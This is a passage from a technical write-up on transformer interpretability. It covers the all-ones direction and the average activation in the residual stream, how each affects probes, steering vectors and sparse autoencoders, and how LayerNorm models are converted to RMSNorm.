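A probe that uses only the sign of the component is right whenever the noise doesn't outweigh the signal, which happens for 91% of tokens. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and the best of several hundred random directions is right 54% of the time.

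Suppose the model uses the component to decide whether the next quotation mark should open or close a speech. This matters for one token in 50. On those tokens, deleting the component lowers the probability of the correct answer from 0.60 to 0.22, which raises the loss by ln(0.60/0.22), or about 1.0. The average rise over all tokens is 0.02. Deleting the component along any one of the random directions instead raises the average loss by no more than 0.002.

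A LayerNorm model could have the same component for a different reason. The block that detects quotation marks may write its result mostly along other directions and happen to have weights with a non-zero average.

| Measurement (all invented) | RMSNorm model | LayerNorm model | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average angle | 90° | 90° | 90° |
| Spread of angle | 0.90° | 0.90° | 0.90° |
| Probe accuracy | 91% | 91% | up to 54% |
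| Rise in loss after deletion | 0.020 | 0 | up to 0.002 |

The first three rows don't distinguish the two models. Only deleting the component shows that one model uses it and the other doesn't.

### The published evidence

No one appears to have published results from deleting the all-ones direction in an RMSNorm language model or from probing the per-vector mean. Such results could be part of a paper on another subject, but the work that deals with the direction most closely only measures the component.

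Gupta and colleagues measured angles but did not run a probe or delete the component. They conclude that centring is redundant at inference because, on average, there is nothing to remove. The invented model above would also pass that test, although centring would damage it.

Shirodkar and Narayanan likewise studied what RMSNorm passes on to the next block, not what the block does with it.

In *Revisiting LayerNorm*, Costello, Costello and colleagues (2025) measured the per-vector mean in trained Llama 3 models. They took the largest mean of any token at four points in each layer (the outputs of the two RMSNorms, of attention and of SwiGLU, the gated unit in the MLP) and averaged the four. This average grew with depth, most steeply in the last few layers. They see this as a problem for low-precision arithmetic, which is most accurate near zero. However, a maximum can come from one extreme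 token, and scaling up the whole vector also scales up its mean. They did not report the mean relative to the vector's length or measure it in the residual stream.

In Llama-2-7B, the average cosine of 0.009 and the spread of 0.15° imply that the all-ones component makes up about 0.01% of the squared norm on average. Removing it would change the normalisation scale by about 0.005%, so for typical tokens the model can hardly be using the direction to control that scale. This assumes that a few layers do not have large components of opposite sign that cancel in the averages.

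If the published spread of 0.15° is correct, the angles also limit how strong a signal a neuron can read directly from the all-ones component. That spread corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.17 in the rescaled component, compared with 1 for a random direction, so a neuron would need weights about six times as large along all-ones to get an equally strong signal. The angles alone don't show whether such weights exist, but anyone can check by comparing the published model's weights along all-ones with those along random directions.

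The missing experiment would take one modern data-centre GPU an hour or two at 16-bit precision. This estimate assumes deleting a thousand directions in turn from Llama-3-8B, with 100,000 tokens for each and roughly 16 billion operations per token. The model has 65 normalisation layers to change. Rounding at 16 bits could hide very small differences in loss, so the all-ones deletion and a sample of the random ones would be worth repeating at 32 bits.

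## Keeping the all-ones direction apart from the average activation

Researchers who "subtract the mean" from a model's activations usually average the vectors of many tokens, entry by entry, and subtract the resulting vector, the average activation, from each token's vector. Centring instead subtracts a single number, the mean of that token's own entries, from every entry. Many trained models have a very large average activation, which is easy to mistake for evidence about the all-ones direction.

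### Two averages of the same table

Suppose a model with d = 4 produces these vectors for three tokens:

| | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 | Entry 4 | Per-vector mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 5 | −1 | −3 | −1 | 0 |
| Token 2 | 5 | −2 | −4 | 1 | 0 |
| Token 3 | 5 | 0 | −2 | −3 | 0 |
| Average activation | 5 | −1 | −3 | −1 | 0 |

Every row averages to zero, so no token has an all-ones component and centring changes nothing. Averaging each column gives the average activation, which has a length of 6. The tokens have lengths of 6, 6.8 and 6.2, so the average activation accounts for 90% of their total squared length.

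Conversely, the vectors (3, 3, 3, 3) and (−3, −3, −3, −3) lie entirely along the all-ones direction, but their average activation is zero.

Subtracting the average activation from the three tokens leaves (0, 0, 0, 0), (0, −1, −1, 2) and (0, 1, 1, −2). The cosine between tokens 2 and 3 was 0.72 before the subtraction, because both contain the same large vector, and is −1 afterwards.

The bottom-right cell of the table connects the two averages, because the mean of the average activation's entries always equals the average of the tokens' per-vector means. The average activation therefore has a nonzero all-ones component exactly when the per-vector means do not average to zero across tokens.

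| Operation | Effect on the all-ones component | Effect on the average activation |
|---|---|---|
| Centring each vector | Removes all of it | Removes only its all-ones part |
| Subtracting the average activation | Removes the constant part and leaves the variation between tokens | Removes all of it |

Applying both operations gives the same result in either order.

### Large average activations in GPT-Neo and GPT-2

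GPT-Neo 125M's token embeddings are an extreme case. Their average length is 11.4, and the mean embedding has a length of 11. The average cosine between two embeddings is 0.93, which falls to 0.002 after subtracting the mean embedding. For vectors of similar length, the average cosine is roughly the squared ratio of the mean vector's length to a typical vector's length, which here is (11/11.4)² ≈ 0.93. GPT-2 Small's embeddings have a smaller offset, with an average cosine between 0.2 and 0.3.

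Residual stream activations are also offset from the origin. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues measured this offset in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) by taking the average cosine between pairs of token vectors at each layer. All four sizes of GPT-2 had an offset at every layer, and it rose in the last few layers. GPT-J and GPT-NeoX also had substantial offsets, while Llama-2 7B and 13B had much smaller ones.

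GPT-J resembles the three-token example. Its vectors share a large common part, but their average component along the all-ones direction is within the range expected by chance.

A large component shared by the activations could explain the narrow spread of Llama-2-7B's angles only if the activations of two tokens in the same layer had an average cosine of about 0.97. Jorgensen and colleagues found much lower average cosines in Llama-2 than in GPT-J. Since a cosine cannot exceed 1, GPT-J's average can't be much higher than 0.97, which almost rules out this explanation for Llama-2-7B. Jorgensen and colleagues did not test Llama-3.

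Newer models have these offsets too. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) compares the embeddings of six models, including Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3, and subtracts the average embedding before computing cosines. Without this step, pairs of related words and pairs of unrelated words both had high cosines. The average embedding of GPT-OSS-120B had a length of 22, about a hundred times that of the other models' averages. Length alone does not show how much the average dominates a model's embeddings, because the scale of embeddings differs between models.

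Why models develop such offsets is unclear. One conjecture is that an offset preserves information about a feature's strength when normalisation rescales the vector. Suppose a feature has unit direction f. Normalisation maps 0.5f and 5f to the same point, so the difference in strength is lost. If the stream also contains a constant vector of length 3 orthogonal to f, the cosines with f become 0.16 and 0.86, and later blocks can distinguish the two strengths. In a LayerNorm model, a constant vector along all-ones could not do this, because centring would remove it before the rescaling.

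### The average activation in Qwen3-0.6B

The most detailed measurements of an average activation come from Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training*. They trained a model with the Qwen3-0.6B architecture on 100 billion tokens and recorded its activations during training. They wanted to train models with 4-bit numbers. The numbers in a block share one scale, set by the largest, so a single very large activation leaves little precision for the rest.

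They stacked the token vectors as the rows of a matrix and computed its leading singular direction, the direction that accounts for the most squared length over all tokens. Late in training, the average activation at the input to the last layer's MLP had a cosine of nearly 0.99 with this direction. Almost every token had a positive component along the average activation, whereas the components along the second singular direction had mixed signs.

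The average activation also grew during training relative to the typical length of the tokens' activations, mostly in the early and middle layers. Its direction stayed close to the leading singular direction throughout.

Cao and colleagues then took the largest 0.1% of all entries and calculated the share of each that came from the average activation. They defined this share as the coordinate's squared average divided by the squared entry. For example, an entry of 40 in a coordinate that averages 39 has a share of 39²/40², or about 95%. The average activation contributed little to the largest entries early in training, but by late training its median share in deep layers was about 95%.

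Cao and colleagues applied this result by subtracting the average activation, handling it separately, and converting the remainder to 4 bits. In simulated 4-bit training of the 0.6B model, the subtraction narrowed the loss gap with 16-bit training from 2.70% to 1.19%. In a 7B mixture-of-experts model, the gap narrowed only from 1.03% to 0.81%.

Centring is not a substitute for subtracting the average activation. In the three-token example, centring leaves every 5 in place, while subtracting the average activation leaves no entry larger than 2.

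#### An all-ones vector over tokens

Cao and colleagues' analysis also includes a vector of ones, but it has one entry per token, so it would be (1, 1, 1) in the three-token example. The all-ones direction of the residual stream has an entry for each of the d dimensions, which gives (1, 1, 1, 1) in the example.

They use the token vector to describe how evenly a singular direction is spread over the tokens. If the leading direction's contributions to the tokens line up with (1, 1, ..., 1), every token contains about the same amount of that direction. This does not determine where the direction itself points in the residual stream.

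The three-token example reproduces the main Qwen3 result. Its average activation has a cosine above 0.999 with the leading singular direction, but its cosine with the all-ones direction of the stream is exactly zero. The Qwen3 results therefore don't show that the model has an unusual all-ones component.

### Subtracting the average to make steering vectors

Steering means adding a vector to the residual stream while a model generates text, to push its output towards some property. To find such a vector, one can run the model on texts that have the property and average its activations. Jorgensen and colleagues explain why this works poorly by splitting each activation into three parts:

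x_i = α_i f + b + v_i.

Here f is the direction for the property, α_i is its strength in token i, b is an offset common to all text, and v_i is everything else. Averaging over many tokens cancels most of the v's but leaves b. If b is large, adding the average mostly moves the stream along b, which is unrelated to the property.

They fix this by subtracting the average activation over ordinary training text, which is approximately b. They call this "mean-centring", although it does not subtract any token's own mean.

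They tested it on GPT-2 XL with 200 short stories in each of three genres: fantasy, science fiction and sports. They averaged the layer 29 activations for each genre and found the tokens whose embeddings best matched each average. Before the subtraction, the top five tokens were the same for all three genres: "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful". After the subtraction, the fantasy list began with "enchanted" and "mystical", and the sports list included "victorious" and "cheering".

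One experiment in GPT-J used vectors for six simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital. Adding the vectors at layer 15 gave the right answer 29.2% of the time without subtracting the average activation and 45.7% of the time with the subtraction. Most of the gain came from the capitals task and from translating English into French. Subtracting the average did not help at every layer, and the size of a layer's offset did not predict how much it helped.

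Many steering methods remove the offset without a separate step. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (Zeng, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) averages the activation differences within 100 pairs of inputs, such as "a person is happy" and "a person is sad". Both members of a pair contain the same offset, so it cancels. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) averages the activations for each concept, then subtracts the mean of those averages from every activation.

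These methods cancel the part that all inputs have in common, but none is designed to remove the all-ones component. If happy sentences have a higher per-vector mean than sad ones, that difference stays in the steering vector.

### Testing whether the average activation points along all-ones

Cao and colleagues do not report the cosine between Qwen3's average activation and the stream's all-ones direction. Anyone with the activations can compute it quickly, layer by layer:

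1. Scale every token's vector to the same length and average them. Leave out the first token of each sequence and any other extremely long vectors, then repeat with them included.
2. Divide the mean of the average activation's entries by their RMS. This is its cosine with all-ones.
3. Compare the result with 1/√d, the typical size by chance.
4. As a second control, flip the signs of the average activation's entries at random, recompute the cosine, and repeat this several thousand times.

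The sign flips preserve the magnitude of every entry, so they account for an average activation with a few very large coordinates. The cosines computed after flipping also have a standard deviation of exactly 1/√d, but they may not be normally distributed.

Extremely long vectors need separate treatment because they may not cancel in the average. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that in Qwen3-4B, the vectors of tokens with unusually large activations keep nearly the same direction across inputs and later layers. If the vectors for 512 tokens were averaged without rescaling, one such vector 74 times as long as the rest would shift the average by 14% of a typical vector's length.

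Each layer has only one average activation, no matter how many tokens we average over, so the best check is again to repeat the test on models trained from different random seeds.

For GPT-2 XL, the published angles already give a rough answer. Once all token vectors have length 1, the all-ones component of their average is simply their average cosine with all-ones, which is −0.199. The length of the average is √s, where s is the fraction of squared length that the tokens have in common. The cosine between the average activation and all-ones is therefore

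−0.199/√s.

Since s cannot exceed 1, the cosine between the average activation and all-ones is at least 0.199 in magnitude, about eight times its typical size by chance. If s is 0.61, the cosine is −0.25. GPT-2 XL's average activation therefore has an unusually large all-ones component in at least some layers. The published figure appears to combine all layers, so it doesn't show whether this is true of every layer. Even at −0.25, only about 6% of the average activation's squared length lies along all-ones.

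### Cosines and lengths

Researchers often use the cosine between two activations to judge how similar they are. An all-ones component affects this cosine in a predictable way. Let c_x and c_y be the cosines of x and y with the all-ones direction, and let x′ and y′ be the centred vectors. Then

cos(x, y) = c_x c_y + √(1 − c_x²) × √(1 − c_y²) × cos(x′, y′).

If both vectors have GPT-2 XL's average cosine of −0.199, the first term is 0.04. Two vectors that are otherwise at right angles therefore have a cosine of 0.04 instead of 0. The component also makes each vector about 2% longer.

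These effects are small compared with those of a large average activation. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) grouped activations from layer 6 of Pythia-160m into clusters and compared the cluster centres. Their average cosine similarity was 0.362, and subtracting the average activation reduced it to 0.002. In the vision model DINOv2, the same subtraction reduced it from 0.298 to −0.001.

A larger all-ones component can make cosines badly misleading. The vectors (14, 11, 9, 12) and (9, 12, 14, 11) have a cosine of 0.95, but after centring they are exact opposites, with a cosine of −1. LayerNorm passes only the centred vectors on to the next block.

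If every block in a model reads the residual stream through LayerNorm, cosines and lengths are best computed after centring the activations. LayerNorm removes the all-ones component before any block can use it, so including that component only distorts the comparison. Centring the weights that write to the stream beforehand has the same effect on every activation.

RMSNorm keeps the all-ones component in each block's input, so centring the vectors before comparing them would remove part of what the blocks receive. Centring makes very little difference if the component is as small as it appears to be in Llama-2-7B, but this needs checking in each model.

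Whether to subtract the average activation is a separate decision from centring, and it does not depend on the type of normalisation. LayerNorm and RMSNorm models can both read the average activation, except for its all-ones part under LayerNorm. Subtracting the average shows how tokens differ from one another. Comparing tokens in a LayerNorm model may call for both centring and subtracting the average, since centring alone would leave most of what GPT-J's activations have in common.

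### Probes and steering strength

Subtracting the average activation makes no difference to a linear probe with an adjustable constant term. If x is an activation, m the average activation and w the probe's weights, then w · (x − m) equals w · x minus the fixed number w · m, which the constant term can offset.

Centring changes what a probe can learn, because it removes one dimension that varies between tokens. In a LayerNorm model, centring the inputs and scaling them to length √d limits the probe to the information the blocks receive.

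The right way to prepare an RMSNorm model's activations for a probe is to divide each one by its RMS and keep its mean. Centring would remove a signal like the invented model's quotation-mark component, so the probe couldn't detect it.

A steering vector's all-ones part has no effect in a LayerNorm model, but it can make the vector seem stronger than it is. Zeng and colleagues scale each steering vector to length 1 and then multiply it by a chosen strength. In a LayerNorm model, if half of the vector's squared length lies along all-ones, the part that affects the model is 29% shorter than intended. Centring the vector before scaling it avoids this and makes strengths comparable between vectors. In an RMSNorm model, the all-ones part may contribute to the steering, so centring the vector could weaken or change its effect.

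### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders learn their dictionaries from activations that researchers have already prepared, so centring at that stage limits which directions they can find.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained such autoencoders at OpenAI on GPT-2 Small and GPT-4. They centred every input vector and scaled it to length 1, both before passing it to the autoencoder and before measuring the reconstruction error. The autoencoder itself is

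z = TopK(W_enc (x − b_pre)),

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre.

The encoder matrix W_enc scores every dictionary entry, and TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder matrix W_dec then adds up the corresponding directions to produce the reconstruction x̂.

The vector b_pre starts at the geometric median of a sample of activations, which is the point with the smallest total distance to them, and training then adjusts it. The geometric median resembles the average activation but is less sensitive to outliers. The method subtracts each vector's own mean first and then b_pre, which is the same for all tokens.

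The centring loses nothing for GPT-2 Small, because Gao and colleagues took the activations directly after LayerNorm, with the gain moved into the attention weights, and these vectors already had a mean of zero. They chose this position because it matches how the model uses the stream. GPT-4's full architecture is not public, but the same reasoning applies if it also reads the stream through LayerNorm.

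OpenAI later trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million dictionary entries on the middle layer of GPT-4o. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes this autoencoder and cites Gao and colleagues for details of the training parameters.

In an RMSNorm model, the same preparation would delete a component that the blocks can read. The autoencoder could not learn a feature stored along the all-ones direction, and the reconstruction error would not reveal the omission, because it is measured against the centred vectors.

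Putting the reconstruction back into the model could reveal that the all-ones component is missing. But when Gao and colleagues did this with their largest autoencoder, GPT-4's loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of the compute. An increase that large could easily hide the effect of one missing direction. Deleting only the all-ones component from the original activations isolates its effect.

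The average activation can also distort how an autoencoder is evaluated. In the three-token example, predicting (5, −1, −3, −1) for every token leaves only 10% of the total squared length unexplained, although this prediction doesn't capture any differences between the tokens. Gao and colleagues avoid this by dividing the autoencoder's error by the error from always predicting the average. *Ablating Archetypes* identifies a similar problem in tests of whether repeated training runs find the same dictionary. Directions that stay close to the average activation look stable across runs, even if the autoencoder has learned nothing useful.

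To look for information along all-ones in an RMSNorm model, one can train the autoencoder on vectors divided by their RMS but not centred. The vector b_pre can absorb a constant offset, so the dictionary can describe the variation. A dictionary direction with a large cosine with all-ones would then be a candidate for a stored feature, which one could confirm by deleting it. Large dictionaries need a strict threshold because they have more directions that could align with all-ones by chance. At d = 4096, there is a less than 5% chance that any of 16 million random directions has a cosine with all-ones beyond 0.1.

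## Removing the direction from a trained model's weights

In a pre-norm LayerNorm model, no block receives the all-ones component, so deleting it from the weights leaves every prediction unchanged. The mean that LayerNorm subtracts is then already zero, so the simpler RMSNorm can replace it. The conversion happens once, on the stored weights, and needs no training.

### The procedure

The stream's mean is the sum of the means of the embeddings and of all block outputs. If each of these is zero, the stream has a zero mean for every input. Jiang and colleagues base their conversion on this. With the gain, the bias and a final check included, it goes as follows:

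1. Centre the embeddings. Subtract from each token's embedding the mean of its own entries, and do the same to the position vectors if the model adds any.
2. Centre what the blocks write. Replace each writing matrix W by (I − **11**ᵀ/d)W, where **11**ᵀ is the d × d matrix of ones. This subtracts from every column of W that column's average. Centre the output bias in the same way.
3. Fold LayerNorm's gain and bias into the reading weights. Multiply each column of the reading matrix by the matching gain, and add the original reading matrix times LayerNorm's bias to the block's own bias. The output layer needs this too.
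4. Replace every LayerNorm with an RMSNorm that has no gain and the same ε.
5. Run the same text through both models and compare the outputs.

Step 2 works because centring is linear. If a block's activations are a, its output is Wa + b. Subtracting the output's mean gives (I − **11**ᵀ/d)Wa plus the centred bias, which is what the new weights produce. The converted model therefore doesn't need to centre each token separately, as the original does, because the subtraction is built into its weights.

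### A worked example

Suppose a block has two neurons that write to a stream with d = 4. Each column of weights belongs to one neuron.

| Stream entry | Original weights | Centred weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | (2, 0) |
| 2 | (1, 0) | (0, −1) |
| 3 | (0, 2) | (−1, 1) |
| 4 | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| Column means | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |

If both neurons have an activation of 1, the block writes the sum of the two columns. The stream starts as the running example, (4, 1, −1, 2).

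| | Original model | Converted model |
|---|---|---|
| Stream before the block | (4, 1, −1, 2) | (2.5, −0.5, −2.5, 0.5) |
| Block output | (4, 1, 2, 1) | (2, −1, 0, −1) |
| Stream after the block | (8, 2, 1, 3) | (4.5, −1.5, −2.5, −0.5) |
| After LayerNorm | (1.67, −0.56, −0.93, −0.19) | (1.67, −0.56, −0.93, −0.19) |
| After RMSNorm | (1.81, 0.45, 0.23, 0.68) | (1.67, −0.56, −0.93, −0.19) |

In the converted model, LayerNorm and RMSNorm both give the result that LayerNorm gave in the original. Replacing LayerNorm with RMSNorm without first centring the weights would give the bottom-left vector instead.

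Suppose the next block's LayerNorm has gains of (1, 2, 0.5, 1) and no bias, and one of that block's neurons has reading weights (1, 0, 1, 0). Folding turns these weights into (1, 0, 0.5, 0). The neuron's input is about 1.21 with or without folding.

The original column means cannot be recovered from the converted weights. Jiang and colleagues give the reverse conversion, in which adding any constant to all the entries of a column produces a LayerNorm model with the same predictions. Anyone who wants to study the all-ones component will therefore need the original weights.

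### Why the writing weights have to change

Centring the writing weights stops the mean from affecting either the neurons' responses or the length by which RMSNorm divides. Centring the reading weights instead would remove only the first effect, so it is not enough to replace LayerNorm with RMSNorm.

A model that uses one matrix for both input embeddings and output scores needs a separate copy for each. Step 1 centres the input embeddings, but the output layer needs the original values. LayerNorm's gain and bias usually give the final vector a non-zero mean, so centring the output matrix would change each token's score by a different amount. Folding the final gain into a shared matrix would also change the input embeddings.

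The simplest solution is to store two copies of the shared embedding matrix. In GPT-2 Small, with 50,257 tokens and d = 768, the second copy adds about 39 million parameters to a model of 124 million. An alternative that uses less memory is to leave the shared matrix unchanged, centre each embedding after looking it up, and keep the gain and bias of the final normalisation layer.

### Simpler models for interpretability

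Researchers who study a model's internals use the conversion to remove a part of the stream that is irrelevant to their analysis. The TransformerLens documentation page *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* recommends centred weights for studying the length of residual stream vectors. For example, centring GPT-2 XL's weights removes its offset of about −1.2 per entry, so the remaining length comes only from components the blocks can read.

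The older TransformerLens loading method, `HookedTransformer.from_pretrained`, centred the writing weights by default. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) announced a new method that leaves the published weights as they are, so users who want them centred have to call `enable_compatibility_mode()`. Measuring GPT-2 XL's per-vector mean could therefore give zero with the old method and about −1.2 with the new one.

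### Storing one number fewer

Once every stream vector has a zero mean, its last entry is redundant because it equals minus the sum of the others. Jiang and colleagues drop this entry and recompute it when needed. For example, (4.5, −1.5, −2.5, −0.5) becomes (4.5, −1.5, −2.5). The remaining entries sum to 0.5, so the missing entry is −0.5.

Each neuron also needs one fewer reading weight. Subtracting a neuron's last weight from all its weights doesn't change the result, because the input's entries sum to zero. This makes the last weight zero, so it can be dropped. For example, weights of (1, 2, 0, 1) become (0, 1, −1), and both versions give 1 for the vector above.

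Jiang and colleagues also define a version of RMSNorm that takes the shortened vector and includes the missing entry when computing the length. They prove that the resulting model, which uses d − 1 numbers per token, is equivalent to the original LayerNorm model, which uses d.

Dropping one entry saves only 0.024% of the stream's size at d = 4096, and graphics processors are much better suited to vectors of length 4,096 than 4,095. Jiang and colleagues found that the shorter vectors sometimes took longer to process. For inference, they suggest padding the vectors with zeros or going back to d entries. For a new model, they suggest keeping a convenient size such as 4,096 and treating the model as the compressed form of a LayerNorm model with 4,097 dimensions.

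### Preparing a model for rotation and trimming

*SliceGPT* uses the conversion for a different reason. It shrinks a model by rotating the stream so that its coordinates line up with the directions of greatest variation, then deleting the coordinates that vary least. The rotation leaves predictions unchanged only if normalisation treats all directions alike, as RMSNorm does without its gain, so LayerNorm models must be converted first.

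The paper reports removing up to 25% of the parameters from Llama-2 70B, OPT 66B and Phi-2 while keeping 99%, 99% and 90% of their performance on test tasks. Llama-2 already uses RMSNorm, but OPT and Phi-2 use LayerNorm.

After the conversion, the stream does not vary along the all-ones direction, so deleting that direction does not reduce performance. But it is only one dimension out of thousands. Nearly all the compression comes from deleting directions that can affect the model's output, which is why performance drops.

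### Which LayerNorms can be converted

The five steps assume a standard pre-norm transformer. Guo and colleagues extended the idea to neural networks in general, where it may be less obvious which weights to centre. They call a LayerNorm "foldable" if centring earlier weights guarantees that the LayerNorm's input has zero mean.

To decide this for a given LayerNorm, one traces its input back through the network. The operation that produced the vector determines what to do next:

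| Operation | What to do |
|---|---|
| Addition | Trace every vector in the sum |
| Multiplication by a single number | Keep tracing back |
| Linear layer, including convolutions and recurrent layers | Stop: centring its weights gives a zero mean |
| Operation whose output always has a zero mean | Stop: no change needed |
| Anything else, such as ReLU, softmax or concatenation | Stop: the LayerNorm is not foldable |

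Every path has to end at a linear layer or at an output that already has a zero mean. Attention and MLP blocks each end with a linear layer, so the search doesn't need to go further into them. The softmax in attention and the activation function in the MLP come before that layer, so they don't prevent the removal.

The software runs the same test in a single pass from input to output. For each vector, it records whether centring weights can give the vector a zero mean and which layers would need to change, so this information is already available when the pass reaches a LayerNorm.

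Centring a layer's weights changes that layer's output everywhere it is used, so the method also requires that no other part of the network depend on the output's mean. Guo and colleagues therefore trace forwards from the changed layers to check that only LayerNorms are affected. A model with an extra output head that reads the stream without normalising it would fail this check, but they note that standard transformers pass.

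#### Results for seven architectures

In GPT-2, every path back through the residual stream reaches the embeddings, which the algorithm does not count as a linear layer, so all 25 LayerNorms fail the strict test. Adding one centring operation after the embeddings makes all 25 foldable. For inference, centring the stored embeddings has the same effect without an extra operation.

| Model | LayerNorms | Foldable as built | Foldable with added centring |
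|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| ViT | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Phi | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| OPT | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| BERT | 25 | 24 | 25 |
| BLOOM | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| VMamba | 51 | 0 | 36 |

Guo and colleagues say that all LayerNorms in the first six models are foldable, referring to the last column. VMamba, a non-transformer vision model, has 15 LayerNorms that the method cannot convert.

BERT is a post-norm model, so the input to each LayerNorm after the first includes the output of an earlier one. The count of 24 foldable LayerNorms assumes that this output is centred, but that is guaranteed only before the gain and bias are applied, and Guo and colleagues leave these out of their derivation. When they are included, the path that skips each block needs its own centring step, as Jiang and colleagues point out. Each conversion would then remove one centring operation and add another, which would cancel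 much of the saving.

### How much faster the converted model runs

RMSNorm needs fewer operations than LayerNorm. Guo and colleagues estimate that this makes the normalisation step 50% to 80% faster. For whole models, they measured a 2% to 12% reduction in inference time on an A100 graphics processor, using a batch of two sequences of 1,024 tokens each. The conversion took less than a tenth of a second on the same type of processor.

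Normalisation's share of the total time limits how much the conversion can save. On a different processor, Guo and colleagues found that LayerNorm took from 7% (in OPT) to 12% (in ViT) of the inference time, so they expected the conversion to save about 4.5% to 7%.

Some of their measurements are hard to reconcile with that limit. With 256 tokens on an A100, OPT's inference time fell by 14.6% with one sequence per batch and by 5.9% with two. The first figure is about twice LayerNorm's share of the time on the other processor. For BERT, the saving grew from 2% with 64 tokens to 25% with 16,384. One would expect the saving to shrink as length increases, because the work in attention grows with the square of the length, while the work in normalisation grows only linearly.

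Part of the difference may come from the software, since they compared their own RMSNorm code with PyTorch's built-in LayerNorm. A faster implementation would save time even if it still did the centring.

The two groups also report different results for larger models. Jiang and colleagues found that normalisation took less than 1% of inference time in GPT-3 XL and larger models, so converting those models could save no more than that. When they used 8-bit arithmetic to speed up the matrix multiplications, normalisation's share rose to 10% in GPT-3 XL and the 2.7B model, and the conversion saved 4%. Guo and colleagues measured savings of 4.2% to 7.7% for GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. The saving depends on the batch size, number format and code, so anyone converting a model for speed should time it in the setting where it will run.

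### What remains is the division

After the conversion, the only non-linear step left in normalisation is dividing by the vector's length. The centring, the gain and the bias are all linear, so neighbouring weight matrices can absorb them. The length varies by token, so no fixed matrix can divide by it.

LayerNorm's division by the standard deviation matters for interpretability because it links every component of the stream to every other. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* describes how Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, removed this step from GPT-2 Small in 2024. The method replaces the standard deviation of each token's vector with a fixed average over many tokens, then trains the model until it adapts.

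The replacement works only in stages. Each change raised the loss from about 3.0 to 3.5, or sometimes 5.0, and 10 to 100 training steps usually brought it back to between 3.0 and 3.1. Changing too much at once could raise the loss to around 8, and it usually didn't recover. The successful schedule started with the normalisation before the MLPs, then attention, then the final layer. The first token of each sequence at first needed its own fixed number because its vector is much longer than the others.

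In 2025, *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2. It added a training penalty for differences between tokens' standard deviations. The table gives the loss on held-out text from OpenWebText. The comparison models had the same amount of extra training but kept their LayerNorms.

| Model | With LayerNorm | Without LayerNorm | Difference |
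|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 |

Longer training did not close the gap. The XL model also failed badly on a few sequences from the Pile, a more varied collection of text. Those failures raised its average loss there to 130, although its median loss was close to the original model's. Removing the centring, by contrast, needs no training and has no effect on the loss.

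In return, removing LayerNorm makes some analyses exact. In the original GPT-2 Small, estimates of an attention head's direct effect are off by about half when the normalisation scale is treated as constant. Without LayerNorm, the scale is constant, so this error is zero.

These models still ignore the all-ones direction. Apollo Research's version folds the centring into the weights that read from the residual stream, which is enough here because the model no longer divides by the vector's length.

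### When the conversion fails

Centring all the embeddings and the weights that write to the residual stream has the same effect as deleting the all-ones component before every normalisation layer. The most serious mistake is to do this to a model that was trained with RMSNorm. Its blocks can use the mean, so removing it changes the outputs.

This mistake can be hard to notice if the component is as small as it appears to be in Llama-2-7B, because the change in the outputs may look like rounding error. Repeating the comparison with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers distinguishes the two, because it makes rounding errors thousands of times smaller but hardly affects a real difference.

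If a LayerNorm model's outputs change after the conversion, one of the weights that write to the residual stream may have kept its mean. Position vectors and output biases are easy to forget. Measuring the mean of each residual vector in the converted model before every normalisation layer helps to locate the uncentred weights. The mean should be zero up to rounding, and the first layer where it isn't comes just after the weights that still need centring.

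Dropout breaks the equivalence during training. For example, if it sets the first and third entries of the centred block output (2, −1, 0, −1) to zero and doubles the others to compensate, the result is (0, −2, 0, −2), which has a mean of −1. The converted model then trains differently from the original unless it centres the block's output again after dropout. Inference is unaffected because dropout is switched off.

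Even without dropout, further training can reintroduce a component along the all-ones direction, because nothing keeps the weight columns centred when the converted model is fine-tuned as an ordinary RMSNorm model. Guo and colleagues avoid this by recentring the weights at every training step, which keeps training equivalent to that of the LayerNorm model as long as there is no dropout.

Concatenation prevents the conversion. If a LayerNorm receives (5, 3) and (1, −1) joined into one vector, it subtracts the joint mean of 2, leaving (3, 1, −1, −3). Centring the two parts separately gives (1, −1, 1, −1), which loses the difference between their means. The layer that produced the first part would need access to the second part to subtract the joint mean in advance.

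Even a correct conversion doesn't reproduce the outputs exactly, because rounding happens at different points in the two models. Jiang and colleagues converted a trained vision transformer, ViT-H/14, and its ImageNet accuracy didn't change. They observed that switching LayerNorm implementations could affect a model more than the conversion did.

Mixture-of-experts models are more sensitive to rounding differences. They send each token to a few of many parallel MLPs, and a tiny difference can change which MLPs process it. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* page therefore suggests skipping all weight processing for these models.

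### Centring the logits is a separate operation

TransformerLens can also centre the output layer, which is easy to confuse with removing the all-ones direction from the stream. The output layer produces one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so logits of (2, 1, 0) and (12, 11, 10) both give about 67%, 24% and 9%.

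The constant shift is also along an all-ones direction, but in vocabulary space, which has 50,257 dimensions in GPT-2. The residual stream of GPT-2 Small has 768. If each row of the output matrix holds one token's output weights, centring the logits subtracts the average row from every row, while centring the reading weights subtracts each row's mean from the entries in that row.

Centring the logits makes it easier to see what each block contributes to a prediction. A block that raises every logit by 5 has no effect on the probabilities, but it could look important if someone examined only one token's logit. Centring removes that contribution.

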